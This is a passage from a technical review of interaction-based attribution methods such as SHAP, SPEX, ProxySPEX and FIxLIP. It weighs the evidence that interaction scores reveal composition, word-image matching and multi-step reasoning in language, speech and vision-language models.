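SHAP's negative scores exaggerate the advantage of interactions, because SHAP is not designed to predict the model's output on randomly masked inputs. Its function must match the model on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, so its average prediction over all masks is the midpoint between those two outputs, regardless of the model's outputs on partly masked inputs.

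In the "never fails" example, SHAP's function predicts 0.5 on average, while the true average is −0.25, and its R² is −0.64. Shifting every prediction down by 0.75 raises R² to 0.18, the highest any additive function can reach here. So a negative R² can come largely from a wrong constant, and it does not show that SHAP ranks the words badly.

The same problem affects interaction indices. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, Faith-Shap with pairs scored −19.14, while an additive regression scored 0.38. On the shortest reviews, Shapley-Taylor with pairs scored 0.72, below the additive score of 0.84. With triples, it averaged −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words. Errors in estimating the scores probably contribute to such extreme values. But the results show that interactions improve predictions on random masks only if the analyst fits them for that purpose.

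The fair additive baseline is a linear function fitted to the same random masks. Butler and colleagues use LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero.

### Results with fewer masks

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs with fewer masks. They added MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and used CLIP to measure how well each image matches its caption compared with other image–caption pairs.

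| Data set | Inputs | Parts per input | Masks per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20 | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | 768–7,168 |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 patches and words | about 700–4,400 |

ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on 1,000 fresh masks about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. We would expect this if interactions matter, because more masks reduce the sampling error in an additive fit but cannot raise the limit on its accuracy.

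SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when it had many masks. For 100 sentences, these tests used at most about 5,300 masks, enough for 32 bins in each of SPEX's three rounds, whereas the earlier tests used 256 bins. With only 32 bins, large coefficients share bins too often for SPEX to separate them. In the removal test, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews, even with the largest number of masks, but ProxySPEX beat LASSO on all four data sets. An analyst who can run the model only a few thousand times may therefore do better with an additive fit than with SPEX.

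Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to decide which of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep. The pruned model answered more held-out history questions correctly than models pruned with LASSO or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

### Comparing explanations of the same size

These experiments give the competing methods similar numbers of masks, but the interaction methods produce larger explanations. On the shortest reviews, SPEX uses 370 terms on average, while an additive function has at most 16, including the constant. A better fit is unsurprising with more than twenty times as many terms. On the captioned photographs, ProxySPEX uses about 200 terms, while LASSO uses at most 86.

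The comparison favours interactions more clearly on long reviews. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX predicted better than the additive regression with only 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words. SPEX also used far fewer terms than the regression on all pairs. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX reached nearly the same R² with 79 terms as that regression did with between 529 and 2,017.

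If the Fourier coefficients are known exactly, the k largest of any order explain at least as much variance as the k largest single-part coefficients, because the single-part coefficients are among the candidates. A plot of R² against k for both would show how large the advantage is when the coefficients are estimated with error. Comparing them at equal k would still understate the effort of reading interactions, since a term over three sentences takes longer to interpret than a score for one. Counting the parts named in each explanation might be fairer.

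### Predictions near the original input

Uniform random masks remove about half of the input. With 100 sentences, only about four masks in 100,000 remove 30 sentences or fewer. A high R² on these masks is therefore almost no evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting one or two sentences from the full text.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fit scores for single parts and pairs to masks that keep each part with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For each possible number of parts, they find the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity between image and caption, then measure the difference in CLIP's actual output. On 1,000 captioned images, a probability of 0.7 gave better results when up to half of the input was missing, and 0.3 gave better results beyond that. Lightly masked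 inputs are therefore the better choice for fitting a surrogate to study small edits. But even a probability of 0.7 removes 21 of 70 parts on average.

Explanations with pair scores generally did better than single-part scores in these tests, though their accuracy fell as the number of parts rose. XCLIP, an interaction method that scores only pairs linking a word to an image patch, failed to rank the sets correctly, probably because it leaves out the effects of single parts and pairs within the image or the text.

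Related evidence comes from a setting where the parts are training tasks. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) found that surrogates with second-order effects had a 25% higher correlation with the true effect of leaving out one task than linear surrogates did. This test stays close to the full set of tasks, but removing a task from training is quite different from removing a sentence from a prompt.

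For text, the most direct check is to replace words with synonyms instead of masking them. In a prompt that Kang and colleagues adapted from the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly about 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues report that replacing them with words such as "tram" had little effect. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This result supports SPEX over SHAP on ordinary text, but it comes from a single prompt. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether "trolley" contributes at all.

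On the same prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Deleting the final sentence, a remark about not having stretched, raised this to 20.8%. SPEX had given many of the words in that sentence negative individual scores and had also identified a three-word interaction. This result is weaker evidence for interactions because LASSO might have found the single-word effects too.

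The results of removal tests also depend on how the analyst removes the words. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with another method and found that deletion made single-word explanations look better on short film-review sentences but worse for most models on full-length reviews. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the explanations had win rates below 50%, which *ICE* classifies as actively misleading. A claim that interaction scores beat additive scores in a removal test is more convincing if it holds under both methods.

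### Tests by other groups and on larger models

Thies and colleagues, who did not develop SPEX or ProxySPEX, tested ProxySPEX on 30 image–caption pairs with CLIP. Their own method, ProxySHAP, reached a similar R² with substantially fewer model runs. All the methods in this test use interactions, so the test does not replicate the advantage over LASSO. Thies and colleagues also do not subtract the mean output v̄ in the denominator of R². If the outputs average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, always predicting 0.25 scores 0.96 instead of 0. Their figures can be used to rank methods on the same inputs but are not comparable with those for SPEX.

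In their wider tests of how accurately each method estimates Shapley interactions, linear regression with interaction terms was competitive with boosted trees, and sometimes better, until it had too many terms. This agrees with the strong results for pairs in the SPEX experiments. For inputs of a few dozen parts, ordinary regression on all pairs is a strong alternative to more elaborate searches.

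The evidence on large language models is limited. The language models in the R² tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and Butler and colleagues report the size inconsistently, naming 8-billion-parameter Llama models in their main text and a 3-billion-parameter one in the appendix. The trolley prompt is the only test here on a commercial model. A larger model could depend more on combinations of sentences, or it could answer correctly from fewer clues and so show more redundancy. We can't determine which from the results on small models.

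### Whether people can use group scores

Scores that predict the model well are of little use to a reader who cannot interpret them. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that even single-part scores gave people only marginal help with a decision task and sometimes led to worse decisions. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) noted that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand, and called for user studies. Kang et al. and Butler et al. still list this difficulty as a limitation of their methods.

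*MultiViz* (2022) tested whether people could predict a model's output from visual explanations. The participants had or were working toward a science or engineering degree. Some saw only which parts of each modality, such as the image or the text, mattered. Others also saw interactions between the modalities, and further groups also saw information about the model's internal features. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same study, with 15 users, three data sets and 20 examples per setting. On two tasks that combine modalities, each added type of information made people's predictions more accurate and more consistent with one another.

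This study is the best evidence that people can use interaction scores, but it was small, and highlighted links between words and image regions are easier to understand than 80 signed terms over groups of sentences. Three machine-learning experts helped set the requirements for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays higher-order interactions. They wanted to see whether each interaction raised or lowered the prediction and what was unusual about the particular case. Fourier coefficients do not directly show whether an interaction raised or lowered the prediction, because a parity term changes sign whenever one of its parts is masked.

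Asking people whether an explanation looks right would not show which kind of score predicts the model better. *ICE* found no correlation between how well explanations matched human judgments and how faithful they were to the model, with coefficients below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models tested. A better experiment would give one group LASSO scores and another an equally long list of interactions, then ask both to predict the model's answer after specific sentences are deleted.

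## Evidence on composition in language, speech and images

A phrase is compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are arranged. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts but mean different things because the order differs. Researchers have looked for composition by computing interaction scores for language models, a speech recogniser and models that match images with text. They mostly found large interactions where they expected them, but parts can also interact for simpler reasons, such as being close together.

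### Two readings of a large interaction

A large interaction between two words can mean that the model combines their meanings, or that they belong to a phrase whose meaning can't be built from its individual words. In "black dog", the adjective narrows what "dog" refers to, so the effect of each word should depend on the other. In "kick the bucket", neither "kick" nor "bucket" has its usual meaning, so a model has to treat the phrase as a unit.

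*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi et al., 2025) interprets strong interactions in two ways. In its syntax test, strong interactions between a modifier and the word it modifies count as evidence that the model uses sentence structure. In its idiom test, strong interactions count as evidence that the model does not build the idiom's meaning from its words, because adding up separate effects is a simple form of composition. Both interpretations can be correct, but telling which one applies requires information besides the score, such as a list of idioms.

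Interaction scores also contain little information about word order. Masking removes words but never reorders them, so all 2ⁿ outputs come from the same order. To test whether order matters, an analyst must also run the model on a reordered sentence.

### How the measure differs from Shapley-Taylor

Singhvi and colleagues studied two small language models on Wikipedia text, using sequences of up to 20 tokens. GPT-2 is autoregressive, so it predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT is a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. For two tokens A and B, the score is

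$$\mathrm{STII}_{A,B}=\frac{\lVert\phi(\varnothing)-\phi(A)-\phi(B)+\phi(A,B)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi(\varnothing)\rVert_2}.$$

The paper defines φ(A) as a weighted sum of A's marginal contributions. Taken literally, this makes φ(∅) zero, and the score is undefined because φ(∅) is in its denominator. However, the paper describes the denominator as the size of the output with nothing masked, so φ(A) presumably stands for the output with A masked. The numerator is then the length of a vector containing the joint effect of A and B for each word in the vocabulary.

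This score measures only how far the combined effect of two tokens departs from additivity. It has neither a sign nor a fixed total, so despite its name, it is not the Shapley-Taylor index.

The choice of output scale also affects the results. The outputs are probabilities, and on that scale tokens with large separate effects can interact even if their effects add in log odds. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1. If two tokens each triple its odds, the probability rises to 0.25 with either one and 0.5 with both, so the interaction is 0.1. If each raises the odds by only 20%, the interaction is about 0.003.

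The denominator also depends on the model's confidence. It is close to 1 when one word has nearly all the probability, but only 0.1 when 100 words are equally likely, so the same joint effect gets a score about ten times as large in the second case. This may help explain why average scores are around 0.5 to 0.6 for GPT-2 but only 0.2 to 0.3 for BERT, which usually has more context for its predictions and so may be more confident.

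### Distance and syntax

In both models, interactions became weaker as the two tokens got farther apart, and as the pair got farther from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text as a bag of words, meaning a collection of words without structure. But the interactions may weaken because distant tokens have little effect of any kind. The results would support the conclusion only if interactions shrank faster than the tokens' separate effects, and the paper does not compare the two.

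Because distance matters so much, the test of syntax compares only pairs with the same spacing and the same distance from the predicted token. It measures syntactic distance by counting the links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", "are" is directly linked to "keys", five positions away, but is three links from its neighbour "cabinet".

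For GPT-2, all 15 statistically significant correlations between syntactic distance and interaction were negative, so words with a closer grammatical link interacted more. Closeness in the text cannot explain this result, because the comparison holds it fixed. For BERT, five of the ten significant correlations were negative and five were positive. The correlations range from −0.05 to −0.09, so syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, although the paper calls the relationship strong.

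The contrast between the two models also reversed between versions of this project, so we should not draw general conclusions from it about the two types of model. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of this work, used the same models and text collection but sequences of up to 50 tokens. All the significant correlations in that version were negative in both models, and they were stronger in BERT. An earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, likewise concluded that masked models rely more on syntax.

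Natural text also provides no known correct answer for checking interaction methods, because nobody knows which grammatical rules GPT-2 uses. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) therefore tested the methods on models that had learned a known grammar.

### Idioms

The evidence on idioms is better controlled. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find two kinds of fixed expression. In strong expressions, such as "close call", the words lose their usual meanings. In weak ones, such as "near miss", the words often occur together but keep their meanings.

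In both models, tokens from the same expression interacted more than the average pair with the same spacing and the same distance from the predicted token. Strong expressions also scored higher than weak ones, whereas frequent co-occurrence alone should have given both kinds about the same score. The preprint's results were broadly the same, although in GPT-2 the pattern appeared mainly at longer distances.

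This supports the view that large interactions can mark phrases whose meanings do not come from combining the meanings of their words. Another possible explanation is that words in strong expressions have larger separate effects on the prediction, which would raise their scores on a probability scale. Repeating the calculation with log probabilities would help to rule this out. Replacing a word would test whether the interaction comes from the idiom. If it does, the interaction in "kick the bucket" should fall sharply in "kick the pail".

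### Consonants and vowels

The shape of the mouth during a vowel depends on the consonants around it, so the same vowel sounds different in different words. Listeners need the neighbouring consonants to identify the vowel. Consonants are generally easier than vowels to recognise in isolation.

Singhvi and colleagues looked for this dependence in wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on 960 hours of English. They took 198 recordings, about 20 minutes in total, and used software to mark where each speech sound begins and ends. They replaced short slices of audio with silence and measured the interactions between consecutive slices near each boundary. Interactions were stronger at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. Consonants that leave the mouth more open, such as the first sound in "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours than consonants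 that briefly block the air, such as "p".

Every pair consists of consecutive slices, so distance in time cannot explain the difference, but loudness might. Vowels and open consonants are louder than closed consonants, as the preprint notes, so replacing them with silence changes the recording more. Larger changes can produce larger interactions even if the model does not use the consonant to identify the vowel. Replacing each slice with noise of the same loudness would be a useful control.

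The preprint also includes results for image classifiers, which the final paper leaves out. Pixels near the edge of an object interacted less with their neighbours than other pixels did. The suggested cause was image compression, which distorts the pixels around edges and may hide small changes.

### Matching words to image regions

CLIP and similar models turn an image and a caption into two vectors and output their similarity. FIxLIP, the method that Baniecki and colleagues used to fit single and pair scores to randomly masked inputs, explains this number by choosing the scores that minimise

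$$\sum_{M\subseteq N}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\bigl(v(M)-\hat v(M)\bigr)^2,$$

where p is the probability of keeping each part and v̂ is the prediction from the single and pair scores. The pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions, and p = 0.5 gives the ordinary Faith-Banzhaf index.

CLIP processes the image and the caption separately, which greatly reduces the computation. For example, 1,000 masked images and 100 masked captions require only 1,100 encodings but give 100,000 similarity values. FIxLIP used about two million values per explanation. Encoding them separately made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about five times faster.

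One of their tests uses the same grid of four photographs as the test of meta-attributions. The text names one to four of the objects in the photographs. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. The table gives averages over 500 inputs for a version of CLIP with 49 image patches.

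| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, single-part scores | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP, word–patch pairs only | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The grid is a good control because the correct location of each object is known. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random explanation, but this holds only if all its values are positive. With random signs, half of the values would be correct and the score would be 0.5. The interaction methods score well above both.

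Single-part scores cannot link words to patches within one caption, so a fairer additive method would explain four one-word captions separately. Judging by the first column, Shapley values would then score about 0.70, closing roughly two thirds of the gap between 0.37 and 0.86. Pair scores still do better, with one explanation instead of four.

However, a model can pass this test without any composition. Suppose that CLIP's image vector were just the sum of a vector aᵢ for each patch, and its text vector the sum of a vector bⱼ for each word. Ignoring the scaling of the two vectors, the similarity would be

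$$v(z)=\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot b_j)\,z_i z_j,$$

with i running over the patches and j over the words. Every term is an interaction between one patch and one word, although the model ignores both word order and the layout of the image. Interactions between words and patches therefore follow from the way CLIP compares its two vectors. They show which words match which regions, but not that the model combines the words.

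It can still be useful to know which words a model matches to which parts of an image. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch of the photograph that contained the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the model was right for the wrong reasons. Single-part scores could have marked both the word and the patch as important, but they could not have shown that the model linked the two.

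### Colours and objects

Attribute binding means assigning each property to the right object. A model that binds colours to objects should distinguish "a black dog and a yellow hydrant" from "a yellow dog and a black hydrant". The sum-of-vectors model above would give both captions the same score for any image.

In one FIxLIP example, a photograph of an elephant and a small bird, both "white" and "bird" interacted with the patch that contained the bird. This doesn't show that the model combined the two words, because "white" could match the patch's colour and "bird" its shape. Evidence of binding requires at least a three-way interaction, in which "white" changes how "bird" relates to the patch, but FIxLIP measures interactions only up to pairs.

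The later work on meta-attributions by Baniecki and colleagues can measure such effects. It treats the words as players and a patch's attribution score as the value function. The interaction of two words is how much they change the patch's score together, beyond their separate changes. One example maps this interaction for "black" and "dog", and for "hydr" and "ant", the fragments into which the model splits "hydrant".

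These two pairs illustrate the two readings of interaction. "Black" and "dog" can combine into a phrase, while "hydrant" is a single word in which the fragment "ant" doesn't carry its usual meaning. The method can detect that the tokens in each pair depend on each other, but an analyst has to know the language to tell a phrase from a split word. The tokens in each pair are also adjacent in the text, so a stronger test would include a mismatched pair, such as "black" and "hydrant", and a second caption with the colours exchanged. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) combines FIxLIP with caption parsing, which could keep fragments of one word from counting as separate parts.

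The larger experiments on meta-attributions test matching, not binding. On the grid test with four objects named, two other single-part methods also improved, as Grad-ECLIP had, with scores on CLIP rising from 0.25 to 0.89 and 0.90. On the larger MetaCLIP-2 model, scores rose from 0.25 to 0.80 for Grad-ECLIP and to 0.86 for one of the other two methods.

A further experiment used FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text, to locate objects in photographs. The existing method ConceptAttention classified 83% of pixels correctly in photographs with one kind of object and 61% in those with several. Averaging its maps over subsets of the concepts raised these figures to 90% and 80%. This improvement comes from a better individual score for each concept, so it is not evidence that interaction scores help.

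### A dog playing with a basketball

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about images. When asked what a photograph showed, the model replied, "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into 48 cells, blurred different sets of cells and measured the log probability of that reply.

SHAP marked the cells with the dog and the ball as important. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between parts of the dog. The negative interactions indicate redundancy, since the model can recognise a dog from some of its parts. Kang and colleagues interpret the positive interactions as a sign that the model understands the relation between the two objects.

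Closeness alone is unlikely to explain the interaction between the dog and the ball, because neighbouring parts of the dog interacted negatively. The interaction also can't be explained by the word "dog" depending only on the dog's cells and "basketball" only on the ball's, because those two effects would add in log probability and produce no interaction.

The words "playing with" could produce the interaction, though. Suppose they have a probability of 0.8 when both objects are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Their contribution to the interaction is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. A model would show this if it wrote "playing with" whenever a picture contained a dog and a ball, whatever the dog was doing. The example's one photograph is not enough to tell whether the model has this habit or understands the scene. An analyst could repeat the calculation with the same sentence and a picture of a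 dog asleep beside a ball. If the interaction were just as strong, the presence of both objects would be enough to explain it.

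## Evidence on multi-step reasoning

A question takes several steps when its answer depends on an intermediate result missing from the question. For example, a model may have to find the town where a scientist was born before it can name the country. Interaction scores seem well suited to such questions because the answer depends on several sentences together.

### From joint need to reasoning

The case for treating interactions as evidence of reasoning goes like this:

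1. A model that reasons in several steps needs several facts together to reach its answer.
2. If a model needs facts together, its output shows an interaction among them.
3. An interaction among facts therefore reveals that the model reasoned from one to the next.

If a model needs two facts together to answer, they interact almost by definition. When the answer appears only if both sentences are present, the joint term is 1, as in game A. Exceptions can occur when a third sentence repeats one of the facts, or when an index averages positive and negative effects to zero. In a short prompt without repetition, though, a model that depends on both facts will usually show an interaction.

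Even if multi-step reasoning always produced interactions, finding interactions would not show that a model had reasoned, because other processes could produce them too. Idioms and neighbouring speech sounds both had large interactions in the experiments on composition, and neither involves a chain of inference.

### A chain and a lookup with the same outputs

Two hypothetical models answer the question about the scientist's country. The chain model takes "Lodz" from "She was born in Lodz", uses it to locate "Lodz is in Poland", and outputs "Poland". The lookup model has stored the answer "Poland" under this exact pair of sentences and outputs it whenever both appear in the input.

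Neither model answers if the analyst masks either sentence, so their value functions are identical and every masking-based index gives them the same scores. Surrogates, their R² and removal tests cannot distinguish the models either. The same is true for longer prompts, as long as the models agree on all 2ⁿ masks.

New inputs can distinguish the chain model from the lookup model. If the analyst replaces "Lodz" in both sentences with an invented town, the chain model still answers "Poland", but the lookup model has no entry for the new pair. If the analyst changes the name in only one sentence, the chain model should stop answering. Masking can't create these inputs because it only removes words.

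A joint term of 1 does give good evidence against some shortcuts. For example, a third model might answer with any country it finds in the text. It would produce "Poland" from the second sentence alone, so its joint term would be 0.

### When the model already knows a fact

Suppose the chain model learned during training that Lodz is in Poland. It then outputs 1 whenever the first sentence is present and 0 otherwise, so the joint term is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The model still takes two steps, reading one fact and recalling the other. If it also knows where the scientist was born, it answers correctly under every mask and every score is zero. A more knowledgeable model can therefore show weaker interactions on the same questions without reasoning any less.

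Models can answer many standard multi-step test questions without all the documents the questions are meant to require. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) started with 3,417 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another collection of multi-step questions. They discarded those that their models could answer with at least one required document missing, which left 1,312 questions, or 38%. Some of the discarded questions may have been easy to guess from a single document, so the filter doesn't only remove questions that models answered from prior knowledge.

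### Finding the supporting sentences in HotpotQA

Each HotpotQA question comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer it. Kang and colleagues used them to compare SPEX with third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. They chose order three because none of their questions needs more than three sentences. If S* is the set of labelled sentences and Sᵢ is the group with the i-th strongest interaction, the recovery rate is

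$$\mathrm{Recovery}(r)=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}.$$

With r = 10, SPEX had the highest rate at every number of masks tested. It also came close to its best result with few masks, while the other two indices needed many more.

On this measure, a pair with one labelled sentence scores 1/2 and a triple with two scores 2/3. But a single labelled sentence scores 1, the same as the complete set, so a method can do well by listing labelled sentences one at a time, without detecting that the model needs them together. The test also doesn't show that interactions reveal evidence that single-part scores miss, because an additive method could score at most 0.3 even with a perfect ranking. There are at most three labelled sentences for it to put in its top ten.

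One example gives more direct evidence. In a text of 128 sentences, the three labelled sentences formed the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found, out of 341,376 possible triples. Chance can't explain that match, which is good evidence that the answer depended on the three sentences jointly. But it is only one example, and the labels mark what a person needs to read. The match suggests that the model used the same evidence as a person would, but the model could have combined it differently. Kang and colleagues could test this more thoroughly by reporting how often the exact labelled set ranks first.

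### The altered trolley problem

In the altered trolley prompt, where the trolley is heading away from the five people, the correct response to "You should not pull the lever" is "True", but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues defined the value function as the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", which is about −2.5 on the full prompt if the model gives no probability to other answers. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", so together these words pushed the model toward "False" more than the effects of smaller groups of them explain.

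Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people. If so, this interaction is a sign of recall. In the replacement test reported earlier, the errors almost disappeared when the four words were swapped for near-synonyms. This supports their explanation, because the swap left the situation unchanged, and a model that reasoned from the situation should have given the same answer.

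This puzzle differs from the classic one in the word "away". If "away from" is changed to "toward", a model that follows the situation should reverse its answer, while a model that has recognised the classic puzzle would say "False" both times. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and had to answer in one word, so the case is a poor guide to how newer models handle the puzzle when they can write out their reasoning.

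### A network that adds integers

With arithmetic, we know what the correct interactions are. Baniecki and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and 760 parameters to compute a + b or a − b for integers from −9 to 9. When a token is masked, the network predicts the average result over the tokens that could fill that position.

When a perfect network receives an input that ends in "− −5" and both operators are equally common, the minus operator alone has no effect, because the number after it averages zero. The −5 alone has no effect either, because it is equally likely to be added or subtracted. Together they raise the result by 5. The correct description is therefore a joint term of 5 with no individual effects, and each token has a Shapley value of 2.5.

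The meta-attributions of the Shapley value came close to this description. They gave −5 only a small effect of its own and attributed most of its score to the minus sign. Integrated Hessians also found the interaction but assigned some of it to the minus sign as a separate effect. AttnLRP, which scores each part individually, gave the two tokens scores with opposite signs.

The interaction is real, but it doesn't show how the network calculates. The network could have stored a value for each of the 38 combinations of an operator and a second number instead of learning what a minus sign does. Its accuracy on pairs of a and b that were not in its training data rules out a simple table of all 722 sums, but not a table of 38 entries, since each of those combinations can occur in training with other values of a.

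### Separating reasoning from memorisation

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, use AND and OR interactions to distinguish what a model works out from the prompt from what it has memorised. Each prompt has a premise, such as "Caren works as a teacher", and a question, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". The parts are words from the question. Lou and colleagues compute their interactions in the original prompt x, in the question alone x_q, and on average over a set X of ten logically equivalent prompts. These prompts rename Caren, rephrase the premise or add an irrelevant fact, such as Tom being a doctor. They then divide each interaction into three terms:

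$$I(S\mid x)=\underbrace{I(S\mid x_q)}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{I(S\mid X)-I(S\mid x_q)}_{\text{in-context reasoning}}+\underbrace{I(S\mid x)-I(S\mid X)}_{\text{chaotic memorisation}}.$$

The chaotic term contains effects of wording that should not matter. It accounted for 7% to 8% of the total strength in all three models tested. In-context reasoning accounted for 39% in OPT-1.3B, 43% in LLaMA-7B and 45% in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary memorisation accounted for the rest.

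The definition counts every interaction with the premise as reasoning, which is what we would like to test. If we treat the premise as one more part, p, the reasoning term for S is essentially the Möbius coefficient of S and p together. A model that copied whatever occupation it found in the text would therefore have a large reasoning share. The version with the doctor partly controls for this, because copying the wrong occupation there would add to the chaotic term. A stricter control would change "colleague" to "patient". The premise would then no longer support "teacher", and the effect should disappear.

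The shares are also hard to interpret because they add absolute values. If the question alone produces an interaction of 1 and the premise removes it, the memorisation term is 1 and the reasoning term is −1. The reasoning share is then 50%, although no interaction remains. This matters because Lou and colleagues found that the premise mainly cancelled memorised interactions, especially high-order ones. Noise could explain part of that result. Suppose a high-order term is +0.5 for the question alone by chance and averages 0 over the ten prompts. The method would record a memorised pattern of +0.5 and a reasoning effect of −0.5 cancelling it.

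The method did lead to one testable prediction. An interaction between "Emily" and "plays" raised the score for "piano", and 76% of it counted as memorisation. Lou and colleagues replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, and the model answered "violin". This confirms that names can override the rest of the prompt. It is weaker evidence about "Emily", whose link to any instrument is far less obvious, so a fairer test would use several ordinary names.

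### Right answers without the first step

Meng and colleagues did not compute interactions, but their filtered questions show what an interaction would leave open. One question asks what government position a film actress later held. The first document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position as chief of protocol. The models could not answer the filtered questions without both documents, so every correct answer depends on the two jointly, as in game A.

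They then asked each step as a separate question. When the documents and the question were in different languages, Gemma-3-27B-Instruct failed the first step for 12% of the full English questions it answered correctly and 33% of the Chinese ones. It also answered both steps correctly for up to 18% of the full questions it got wrong. An interaction between the documents would be present whenever the model answered the full question correctly, whether or not it could name the actress.

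A model that fails the separate question may still have identified her internally. Exact matching may also mark a correct name as wrong because it is in the wrong language. To see whether the first document mattered, Meng and colleagues removed one token at a time and added up the losses for each document. Even when the model failed the first step, the first document received at least a third of the total, and its share was usually larger than when the model answered everything correctly. Because the shares must sum to 100%, the larger share could also mean that the second document mattered less. If the answer needs both documents, removing either one loses the answer, so removal scores can't distinguish a chain from a lookup any better than interactions can.

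Other changes to the prompt were more informative. Inserting documents on similar topics between the two original documents lowered the model's scores more than inserting unrelated ones, and reversing the two originals also lowered its scores. These results suggest that the model used the content of the first document and depended on the order of the facts, which masking does not change.

### Attribution along a chain of facts

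*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) tracks the scores of individual input parts across a diffusion language model's layers and generation steps. Such a model starts with masked text and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The paper's method, DLIG, applies integrated gradients at a chosen layer and step.

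They tested a small model on ProsQA, where the prompt lists facts about made-up categories and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The correct answer follows from a chain of two to five facts, mixed with distractors. For each token, they subtracted its score for the wrong option from its score for the correct one. In the 286 cases the model got right, positive scores fell mainly on the chain, well above the level for random facts, and rose from the first fact in the chain to the last. In the 69 cases it got wrong, the scores favoured the facts it cited in its explanation.

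These results show which facts supported the answer and at what depth, since the concentration was higher in later layers, but not whether the model linked the facts. The rise toward the end of the chain may occur simply because the last fact contains the name of the correct option, so that fact would score highly even if the model only matched words. Aswal and Hudelot could check this by leaving the last fact out of both the chain and the random comparison.

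### Models that write out their reasoning

Written reasoning can make an interaction disappear if the analyst scores a fixed response, because the earlier words of that response stay in the model's input under every mask. With the response "She was born in Lodz. Lodz is in Poland", the word "Lodz" depends only on the first sentence about the scientist and "Poland" only on the second, so the joint term is zero. If the analyst lets the model write a new response for each mask and checks only the final answer, the joint term is 1. The model and prompt are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to state whether they scored a fixed response or the final answers of new ones.

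Path-based methods instead trace how the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Tracing the Evidence*, does this for models that reason about images. It uses attention and the vectors that attention passes on to estimate W, a table of how much each token contributes directly to each later one. It then adds up all the paths:

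$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(\mathbf I-\gamma W)^{-1}-\mathbf I.$$

Here **I** is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of longer paths. The entries of W² cover all paths through one intermediate token, those of W³ cover all paths through two, and so on. For example, if γ is 1 and an image patch contributes 0.02 to the answer directly and 0.06 through each of ten reasoning words, its strongest path contributes only 0.06, but its total contribution is 0.62.

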